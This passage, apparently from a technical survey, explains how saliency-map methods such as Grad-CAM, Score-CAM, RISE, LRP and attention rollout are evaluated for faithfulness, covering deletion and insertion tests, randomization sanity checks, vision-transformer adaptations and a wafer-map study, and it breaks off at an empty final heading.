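A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, and many papers report insertion minus deletion. Suppose an image has four equal regions and a map ranks them A, B, C, D. The probability of "cat" might change as follows:

| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
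| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.25 and an insertion score of 0.70, a difference of 0.45. A map with the opposite ranking would score 0.70 on deletion and 0.25 on insertion, because inserting regions in one order produces the same partial images as deleting them in the reverse order, provided both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels. Insertion therefore also tests whether the lowest-ranked regions can be removed first without much harm. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses "deletion score" for a test that removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher value is better in that paper.

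Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels. Average drop and average increase, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to test Grad-CAM++, also depend on the map's values. They multiply each image by its map and compare the new class probability o_i with the original y_i. Over N images,

Average drop = (100/N) × Σ_i max(0, y_i − o_i) / y_i

Average increase = (100/N) × (number of images with o_i > y_i)

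If the score for one image falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the score for another rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the drops are 25% and 0%, since a rise counts as zero. The average drop is then 12.5%, and the average increase is 50%, the share of images whose score rose. A lower average drop is better, but a map with the value 1 everywhere would get a perfect 0% because it leaves every image unchanged. Its average increase would also be 0%, the worst possible. Broad maps also have an advantage on average drop, because they change the image less.

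### Masked images are unlike the training data

All four measures involve running the network on images of a kind it never saw in training. If the class probability falls when a region is blacked out, the cause may be the lost evidence or the black patch itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites evidence that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. It also lists other choices that affect the results, such as the size of the removed patches and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

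One remedy is to use milder replacements. A blurred patch keeps the colors of the original and removes its texture. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages every score over black, mean-colored and blurred replacements, so that no single one decides the ranking, but the replacements are still unrealistic. ROAD (remove and debias) instead fills each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbors plus a little noise, so that the network can't easily detect the edit. *What Pixels Are Enough?* applies ROAD in both orders, removing the most relevant pixels first and the least relevant first.

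ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with the mismatch more directly. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains that the test removes the top t% of pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what remains. Accuracy should fall sharply if the maps marked the important pixels. In the original experiments, several methods did about as well as a random ranking.

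ROAR is flawed because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognizes a bird by its beak, and the map correctly marks the beak. A classifier trained on beakless birds can learn to use the feet, so its accuracy may barely fall. As a compromise, Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the original network on images with missing patches, though this also changes the network somewhat.

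Another safeguard is to compare the map with a random ranking that removes just as many pixels. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) made this comparison on 200 images, with a blurred image as the replacement. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.081, against 0.211 for the random order, and an insertion score of 0.888, against 0.605. The paper takes this to confirm that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on, which seems too strong. A random order removes scattered pixels and leaves the shape of the hand recognizable until many are gone, while Grad-CAM removes one solid patch. A patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image would be a fairer control.

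The objection is serious, but it doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blur, noise and several other replacements, and the trends stayed the same.

### Why insertion and deletion rank maps differently

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows that the insertion and deletion tests can rank the same methods very differently. On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, while integrated gradients scored 0.27. On deletion, where lower is better, integrated gradients scored 0.029 and RISE scored 0.044. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score down through the layers in shares, much as excitation backprop does with probability, scored lower than both, at 0.014.

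The shape of the maps probably explains much of this. Pixel-level maps are scattered, and blackening scattered pixels quickly ruins the texture of the whole image. RISE's maps are smooth, so insertion reveals connected regions that the network can recognize. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on deletion and more spread-out maps score better on insertion. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also finds that insertion tends to favor broad maps, and advises against using it alone to rank methods.

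*Making Sense of Dependence* argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. This is reasonable, since a good map makes the deletion curve fall while most of the image is still intact. But the paper's own method also does best on deletion, and the later part of a deletion curve uses images as unnatural as those at the start of insertion.

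The disagreement would remain even if every masked image looked natural. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures, two of which resemble single steps of insertion and deletion. Let s be the class probability, x the input and R the part that the explanation selects:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

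Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Low sufficiency scores and high comprehensiveness scores are good. Take a photograph of two cats, for which the probability of "cat" is 0.9. One map marks the whole of the left cat, and another marks the heads of both. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| Map | Only the marked part | Everything else | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
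| Left cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both heads | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The left cat is enough for the label, so its map scores better on sufficiency. It scores worse on comprehensiveness because the right cat is also enough. Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each pair of their three measures can reverse a ranking in this way, and argue that "faithful" leaves open which comparisons should count. That choice has to depend on the purpose. Keeping only the snow tests whether snow alone produces the label "wolf", while removing the snow tests whether the label would survive without it.

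### Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on the same network

Dekdegue and colleagues compared both families on ResNet-50 in their paper on Fusion-CAM. They used random samples of images and changed 1% of the pixels at a time in the deletion and insertion tests. These are their ImageNet results, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Backward pass? | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
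| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 26.32 | 30.15 | 61.19 | 18.23 | 42.96 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 23.60 | 27.25 | 60.08 | 20.94 | 39.14 |
| XGrad-CAM | Yes | 22.53 | 29.15 | 64.48 | 18.30 | 46.18 |
| Score-CAM | No | 20.13 | 32.85 | 64.90 | 21.13 | 43.77 |
| Group-CAM | Yes | 19.29 | 32.25 | 65.48 | 17.86 | 47.62 |
| Fusion-CAM | Yes | 13.25 | 42.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 | 47.86 |

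Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 6.19 points on average drop but by only 0.81 on insertion minus deletion, and Grad-CAM has the better deletion score. XGrad-CAM, another gradient-based method, beats Score-CAM by 2.41 points on insertion minus deletion. A comparison could therefore favor either family, depending on the measure and the methods chosen to represent them.

Average drop also favors Score-CAM. Score-CAM weights each channel by the class score the network gives when the image is multiplied by that channel's feature map, while average drop uses the score when the image is multiplied by the finished map. Score-CAM therefore gives more weight to channels that individually do well on nearly the same test. Dekdegue and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Score-CAM had a lower average drop than XGrad-CAM on all six datasets, but on insertion minus deletion each method did better on three.

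Fusion-CAM is tied even more closely to the measure, because it weights its Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps by the confidence the network retains when the image is multiplied by each map. Its lead on average drop is large, but on insertion minus deletion it beats Group-CAM by only 0.24 points. A broader map also seems to lower average drop, since adding the two maps without weights gave 17.96%, lower than either map alone.

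Other methods optimize the test scores directly, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does for insertion and deletion. A high score then shows mainly that the optimization worked, so it helps that the paper also measures the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class.

XGrad-CAM's combined score is also suspect because it differs from Grad-CAM's by 3.22 points, four times the gap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. The two methods should produce identical maps at ResNet-50's last feature maps, because the network ends in global average pooling (GAP), which makes the gradient uniform across each map. The implementations must have differed in layer, scaling or something else, and the same could be true of other rows in the table.

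Dekdegue and colleagues had found Grad-CAM ahead of Score-CAM by 2.90 points, but Elisha and colleagues found the reverse on the same network and benchmark. When they blackened pixels in steps of 10%, Score-CAM had a slightly better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 14.59 against 14.73. They also introduced four measures for questions such as "why a sports car and not a convertible?" or "why a car?", and adapted the map methods to each question. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of Score-CAM on all four. These differences are small and change direction between studies, so they don't establish that either method is more faithful.

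### Replacing the trained weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network rather than masking images. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, starting at the class scores and working down one layer at a time, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomized single layers and left the others intact. A network with random weights has learned nothing from the data, so a map that stays the same can't show what the network learned in training.

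In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned any real relationship between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the guided maps for a bird image barely changed after every layer had random weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

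The signed values of integrated gradients and gradient × input lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the image shows through regardless of the gradients. Someone who saw only the absolute values could easily mistake a map of a random network for a real explanation.

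Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on how the maps are compared. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns in two pictures. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be only because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs, which resemble one another.

Every method in the study needs a backward pass, so the test did not compare gradient-based methods with response-based ones. Inception v3 ends in GAP and a linear layer, so Grad-CAM's result there should also hold for CAM. Eigen-CAM would fail the first steps of the test because it uses only the feature maps, and randomizing the weights in the layers above them can't change its map.

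### What the randomization test can't show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't prove that the method ignores the network.

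They therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differed from the correct map for a random one. One task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the object from the first group of classes determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy on this task. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, highlighting only the espresso for the fine-tuned network and both objects for a random one.

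The evidence is only a few pictures, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. This is consistent with its failure to separate a cat from a dog in Selvaraju and colleagues' test. A network trained to ignore the baboon may suppress the baboon's features, whereas an ordinary classifier needs the features of both the cat and the dog. So guided backpropagation may reveal what a network has learned to ignore without distinguishing between the classes it knows.

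In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined why two kinds of test rank explanation methods differently. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one and tracked how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, but guided backpropagation does poorly on the randomization test. They attribute the conflict to two flaws in the randomization test.

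The first flaw is that it rewards noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to the lowest possible. A method that returned fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Plain gradient maps resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that they do so well.

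The second flaw is that random weights in the upper layers leave much of the network's behavior in place. Large responses in the lower layers still tend to dominate the output. Binder and colleagues' theorem gives a bound for two groups of units of equal size, where every response in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. When the first group raises the output of a randomly weighted unit, the second group raises it by more at most about 6% of the time. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behavior. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were strongly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and a method whose maps change completely may be less faithful.

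Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also concede that their blurring test is imperfect, because it produces implausible images and depends on the choice of replacement. Guided backpropagation's good result also calls for caution, because the method's maps emphasize edges and texture, which are exactly what blurring removes, so an edge detector might also do well.

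*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs. Smooth MPRT averages each method's maps over several noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which takes away much of the advantage of noisy methods. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex, as measured by its entropy, when all the weights are random. (MPRT stands for model parameter randomization test.)

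### Seventeen methods and twenty measures

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues examined how much the choice of measure matters. Their 2024 benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 map methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures assess faithfulness, six assess stability under small changes and three assess simplicity. The benchmark includes 7,560 combinations of methods, measures, networks and datasets, and the data include 3D scans and point clouds.

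The faithfulness measures often disagreed. On ResNet-50, where 14 of the methods apply, the standard deviation of a method's rank across measures averaged 3.35. Random ranks from 1 to 14 would have a standard deviation of about 4.0, so the measures agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

Agreement between measures also varied by method. For ordinary images, Klein and colleagues combined three networks with three datasets and tested whether a method's ranks varied significantly less across measures than random ranks would. Grad-CAM's ranks did in five of the nine settings, but Score-CAM's did in only one, so a judgment of Score-CAM's faithfulness depends heavily on the measure used. These results don't show which method is more faithful, because measures can also agree that a method is poor.

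Expected Gradients performed best overall and was the only method on which the faithfulness measures agreed in all nine settings. It extends integrated gradients by averaging over many baselines instead of using just one. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it. In their tests, SmoothGrad's averaging did not substantially improve faithfulness and mainly made the maps simpler.

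### Maps with a guarantee of stability

Imperceptible noise added to an image can also change its map without changing the image's label. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, tested 12 methods for this effect on five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images. They labelled the top K% of pixels in each map "important" and the rest "unimportant". They then made 100 noisy copies of each image and certified a pixel only if it kept its label in reliably more than 75% of them.

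The certificate guarantees that the label of that pixel, in a map averaged over noisy copies, will stay the same under any change to the image up to a total size of 0.10. This limit is small, about 0.0003 per value when spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values. The guarantee does not cover the original map.

To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues removed the pixels certified as important from the image, starting with the most important, and tracked the confidence of a ResNet-18. They computed every map at the input and at the last layer with a grid of positions. At the input, confidence fell most steeply after the first step when the pixels were chosen by LRP or RISE, and least when they were chosen by Grad-CAM. At the last layer, removing the first set of pixels changed the predicted label for most methods.

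Grad-CAM's poor result at the input is little evidence of how well it works at the last layer, where people normally apply it. At the input, the "feature maps" are the red, green and blue channels of the photograph. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by a single weight and adds the results, so the map is close to a gray copy of the picture. When Anani and colleagues placed four images of different classes in a grid and checked which one the map marked, Grad-CAM and CAM localized best at the last layer.

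The last layer also clearly shows the problem with masked images. There, plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced grid-like patterns that were very stable but located the right image no better than chance. Removing those patterns still caused a steep fall in confidence. Anani and colleagues suggest that the regular holes disrupted the network without removing relevant evidence.

LRP and RISE had the best balance of stability, localization and faithfulness. LRP needs a backward pass and RISE doesn't, so the two strongest methods came from different families. The weakest results also came from both families. At the input, hardly any pixels of the plain gradient and integrated gradients maps could be certified, and Occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and uses only forward passes, was much less stable than RISE.

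### Better localization without better faithfulness

In the brain tumor study by Akter and colleagues, adding a training objective that rewards consistent heatmaps moved the peaks of Grad-CAM maps into the tumor more often and raised the share of the map's total value inside the tumor from 11.17% to 18.01%. The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers in five rounds using 3,064 scans from 233 patients, keeping all of a patient's scans in the same group.

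The faithfulness tests gave no such clear result:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective | Better version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Extra objective |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
| Removal of whole segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

The insertion and deletion scores varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between the five rounds, more than the difference between the two versions. The measures also disagreed within tumor types. For meningiomas, insertion got worse, from 0.96 to 0.90, while segment removal improved from 0.44 to 0.53. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92 and segment removal fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

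Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, so the difference between them is 0.37 for both versions. A network that gave somewhat higher probabilities to partly hidden scans would produce this pattern even if its maps ranked the pixels no better. Akter and colleagues compared two networks, each with its own maps, so these scores can't separate a change in the maps from a change in the network's confidence. Testing a random pixel ranking on each network would show how much of the rise comes from confidence alone.

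## Vision transformers: attention weights as responses

CAM and Grad-CAM start from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, but a standard vision transformer (ViT) has no such layer near its output. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. ViT-B/16, a common version, divides a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The network also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token, so evidence from the image must reach that token to affect the prediction.

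Self-attention carries the information there. From each token i, a layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, using trained weights. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token and turns the results into weights with a softmax:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Token i receives Σ_j A_ij v_j, a weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A skip connection adds their combined output to the layer's input tokens, and a small fully connected network then processes each token separately.

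The network computes its attention weights during the forward pass, so they are responses, and a map made from them alone is response-based. Other transformer methods use gradients with respect to the tokens or the attention weights, so they are gradient-based.

### Raw attention and attention rollout

The simplest map, raw attention, is the class token's row of A in the last layer, averaged over the heads, with the 196 patch weights arranged in a 14×14 grid. It ignores the earlier layers, where the tokens also exchange information. By the last layer, the token for a cat's ear may contain a good deal of information from the rest of the picture.

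Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to take this mixing into account. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, write it as

Â^(l) = 0.5 A^(l) + 0.5 I

R^(l) = Â^(l) R^(l−1), starting from R^(0) = I

where A^(l) is the attention matrix of layer l averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I stands for the skip connection, through which each token keeps its old content. The map is the class token's row of R after the last layer.

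Take a network with two layers and two patch tokens, and suppose for simplicity that the classifier reads token 1 instead of a class token.

| Layer | Attention A | With the skip connection, Â |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [[0.1, 0.9], [0.1, 0.9]] | [[0.55, 0.45], [0.05, 0.95]] |
| 2 | [[0.6, 0.4], [0.5, 0.5]] | [[0.8, 0.2], [0.25, 0.75]] |

Raw attention from the last layer gives patch 1 a weight of 0.6 and patch 2 a weight of 0.4. Rollout gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45 and patch 2 a weight of 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.55. Rollout ranks patch 2 higher because the first layer had already mixed much of patch 2 into token 1.

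In tests on language models, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched input gradients and the effect of blanking out each token better than raw attention did. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the layers as a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input token. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a rival method, calls attention flow too computationally intense for large language models.

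Rollout simplifies the forward pass. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes its main assumption as tokens mixing linearly in proportion to the attention weights. But a token receives values multiplied by those weights. If one patch has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2, they contribute 0.07 and 0.6, yet rollout ranks the first patch higher. Rollout also leaves out the fully connected networks and treats all heads as equally important. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the tokens actually change.

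### Why rollout is not class-specific

The rollout recursion does not depend on a class. The network computes all its attention weights before the classifier produces any scores, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has the same rollout map whichever animal the user asks about. Randomizing the classifier's weights would not change this map or an Eigen-CAM map.

In models that generate text, attention maps can be made to depend partly on the target. *AtMan* appended the target text to the prompt and collected attention only from those positions. The maps had large artifacts at the last two image patches. On photographs from OpenImages, their mean average precision was 43.6, compared with 65.5 for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect on the output.

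### Bringing the class back in with gradients

Grad-CAM can run on tokens if the token's D numbers play the role of channels. Let F_ik be the k-th number of patch token i in some layer, and N the number of patches. Then

α_k^c = (1/N) Σ_i ∂S_c/∂F_ik

L_c(i) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c F_ik)

and the N values go back into the patch grid. This looks like a direct translation of the original formula, but it can fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the image. At the output of the last layer, the classifier reads the class token and ignores the patch tokens. Changing a patch token there has no effect on the score, so every gradient in the average is zero and the map is blank. Taking the gradients at the class token, or going back to an earlier point in the network, avoids this.

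Gradient-weighted attention keeps the attention matrix and multiplies each weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two methods of this kind in 2021. One combines the attention gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The simpler one, known as GenAtt, uses the attention weights themselves:

Ā^(l) = average over heads of ReLU(∂S_c/∂A^(l) ⊙ A^(l))

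R^(l) = R^(l−1) + Ā^(l) R^(l−1)

This is close to rollout, but with weighted attention instead of plain attention. Suppose token 1 has last-layer weights of 0.6 and 0.4, as in the example above, and that the gradients with respect to them are −1 and 2 for the cat score and 2 and −1 for the dog score. The products are −0.6 and 0.8 for cat, and 1.2 and −0.4 for dog. After the ReLU, this layer contributes only patch 2 to the cat map and only patch 1 to the dog map. The map is now class-specific, but computing it requires a backward pass.

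### How much "we used Grad-CAM" leaves open

On a convolutional network, "Grad-CAM at the last layer" nearly fixes the calculation. On a transformer, someone still has to make several decisions, and each one can change the picture:

| Decision | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Layer | Any of the 12 in ViT-B/16 |
| Quantity treated as the feature map | Tokens before attention, attention weights, outputs of the heads, or tokens at several later points in the layer |
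| Tokens that supply the gradients | The class token, or the average over the patches |
| Target of the gradient | A class score, an image-text matching score or a training loss |
| Order of aggregation | Combine the heads before the ReLU, or after it |

The order in which we sum the heads and apply the ReLU can also change the map. If one head contributes 3 at a patch and another contributes −2, summing first gives 1, while applying the ReLU first gives 3.

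The August 2026 audit *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* lists six quantities that could serve as the feature map. With 12 layers and two sources of gradients, they give 144 maps for one image and one class, not counting raw attention or different targets. The audit shows many of these maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some mark the dog, others mark its surroundings, and a few look almost inverted. Maps from middle layers often looked more plausible than maps from the last layer. A researcher could pick the most convincing map, even unintentionally, without readers being able to tell.

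The audit covered two open archives of conference papers and one journal, and found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly followed one from an earlier paper. Another 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. The remaining 18 cited a paper with a suitable adaptation but didn't report using it. The sample is incomplete, but the gap between 26 and 175 is too wide for that to matter much.

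Of these 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations. In 23, the map was part of a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask, so an unstated choice there can also change the system's results. In 54 papers, the network handled both images and text. Such a network may have a separate attention map for each word of a caption, so the map also depends on which word is chosen.

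The ambiguity also affects comparisons between methods. For their Grad-CAM baseline, Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map, which they described as the best way they had found. Beating that baseline shows an advantage over only one of well over a hundred versions of Grad-CAM on transformers.

### Why gradients mislead in transformers

Even with the right layer and tokens, gradients can measure inaccurately how much each part of a transformer contributes. Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, trace this to operations that multiply or divide one computed quantity by another.

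In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of every input and every bias multiplied by its gradient. Mehri and colleagues call this property FullGrad-completeness. If the network has no biases, summing gradient × input alone gives the exact output. The property fails when a network multiplies variables together. Their example is f(a, c) = a² + c. At a = 3 and c = 9, both terms contribute 9 to an output of 18, but gradient × input counts the squared term twice, giving 18 for a and 9 for c.

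Division has the opposite effect. Take f = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, which gives 0.25. The gradients are 3/16 and −1/16, so gradient × input gives 0.1875 and −0.1875, which add up to 0. The same happens with any function whose output stays the same when all its inputs double. Layer normalization, which transformers apply throughout, is almost exactly such a function, because it subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. A normalized branch can therefore add nearly nothing to the total, while the skip connection beside it counts in full.

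LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so that the totals are correct. It treats the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant. In the division example, holding the denominator at 4 gives 0.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which add up to the correct total. In self-attention, it holds the attention weights constant and sends gradients only through the values. Where the network multiplies two computed branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each, which would reduce the 18 for a² to 9.

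Mehri and colleagues tested the correction by deleting the highest-ranked patches first and measuring the damage to the network's accuracy, so a higher score is better here. These are averages for ViT-B over four sets of 1,000 images:

| Method | Backward pass? | Standard | With LibraGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | No | 26.9 | – |
| Rollout | No | 35.1 | – |
| Raw attention | No | 43.1 | – |
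| Gradient × input | Yes | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| Grad-CAM+ | Yes | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| FullGrad+ | Yes | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| GenAtt | Yes | 53.4 | 55.2 |

The plus sign marks versions that add up maps from many layers. FullGrad+ sums gradient × input over the layers and includes the biases. The method designed for transformers leads without the correction, but the general-purpose FullGrad+ leads with it. Correcting for layer normalization accounts for most of the difference the correction makes. On another transformer, EVA2-S, FullGrad+ scored 48.0 with no correction and 71.7 with the full correction. It scored 65.2 without the part for attention and 49.9 without the part for layer normalization.

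The paper's claim that LibraGrad improves gradient methods "universally" is slightly overstated, since gradient × input fell from 25.5 to 21.6 on X-rays. The correction also holds the attention weights constant, so the map shows what passed through the attention pattern but not which parts of the image produced the pattern. And a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct division among the patches, as integrated gradients already showed.

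### The wafer-map study

Jia and colleagues proposed the "native-readout hypothesis" as a general reason to prefer attention maps on transformers. The hypothesis is that a map tends to be more faithful the closer it is to the operations the network uses to reach its decision. Rollout is computed directly from the attention matrices, whereas Grad-CAM infers importance from gradients. Jia and colleagues don't claim that rollout is exact, and they note that, unlike rollout, the network never averages its heads or multiplies its attention matrices together.

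They tested this on WM-811K, a collection of maps of silicon wafers that show which chips passed or failed a test. The 172,950 labeled maps fall into nine classes, eight types of defect pattern and one for wafers without a pattern. Jia and colleagues shrank the maps to 64×64 pixels and trained four networks from scratch, three times each:

- ResNet18+CBAM, a convolutional network with added attention modules
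- DenseNet121, a convolutional network without them
- ViT-Tiny, a standard transformer with 4×4-pixel patches
- Swin-Tiny, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and merges patches as it goes

Neither rollout nor Grad-CAM suits all four networks, so Jia and colleagues used rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. The study therefore compares pairs of network and method. Rollout can't be applied to Swin-Tiny because the network has no class token and its attention within windows doesn't give a single matrix linking all patches. Grad-CAM can, because Swin-Tiny ends in a spatial grid that it averages before classifying, much like a convolutional network. Swin-Tiny is a transformer in its operations but resembles a convolutional network in how it produces its output, so it helps separate explanations based on these two properties, which would otherwise coincide.

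They measured deletion by setting pixels to zero, the value of the background around the wafer. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. The first two columns of scores cover 594 images from three training runs, and the others cover 198 images from one run.

| Pair | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion, random order | Deletion, RISE map | Deletion with blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
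| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Rollout clearly did best on the main test, and it had the best deletion score in eight of the nine classes. ViT-Tiny was also the weakest classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 79.9% against about 90% for the convolutional networks, so its decisions may have been simpler and easier to explain. Jia and colleagues checked this on 140 images that all four networks classified correctly. The order stayed the same, with scores of 0.216 for rollout and 0.452 to 0.554 for the others.

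RISE, which only needs the network's outputs on masked images, brought all four networks to between 0.091 and 0.130. Jia and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the map methods rather than from what the networks learned. That seems right. RISE also beat rollout by a wide margin, so reading the network's own operators is no guarantee of the best map. (RISE has an advantage on this test, since it chooses important regions by setting pixels to zero and the test removes them the same way.)

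Jia and colleagues ran two ablations on ViT-Tiny to investigate why rollout did better. The class token's attention in the last layer alone scored 0.367, so accumulating attention over all 12 layers helped considerably. Grad-CAM on the last layer scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. From this, they attribute about 42% of the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks to reading attention directly and 52% to using many layers, though they warn that the split depends on the order of the comparisons.

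The 42% is more doubtful than that, because an example Grad-CAM map printed in the study for ViT-Tiny is blank. Averaging the gradients of patch tokens that the classifier doesn't use produces a blank map. If most of the maps were like this one, the score of 0.492 shows that Grad-CAM was attached at the wrong place, not how well a correctly placed gradient map would have done.

Grid size could also explain the gap. Rollout on ViT-Tiny has a 16×16 grid, while Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny has a 2×2 grid. A standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 would also reduce a 64×64 image to 2×2. Each cell of a 2×2 grid covers a quarter of the wafer, which is too coarse for any method to pick out a small defect. Jia and colleagues report that the ResNet maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class, which is roughly what one would expect from four cells.

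The ResNet result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If this network ends like an ordinary ResNet-18, in global average pooling (GAP) and one linear layer, its Grad-CAM map is essentially a CAM, and it is hard to think of a more direct reading of the network's decision. Yet the map ranked pixels hardly better than chance. Jia and colleagues recognize that directness and grid size vary together in their design, and suggest using a ViT with larger patches to separate them.

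The result also depends on how the test removes pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, both convolutional networks overtook both transformers, and rollout dropped from first place to third. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognize. This is plausible, and it would lower rollout's score because its maps pick out small clusters. Still, the large lead in the main test was found with only one of these two ways of removing pixels.

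### Where Grad-CAM does better

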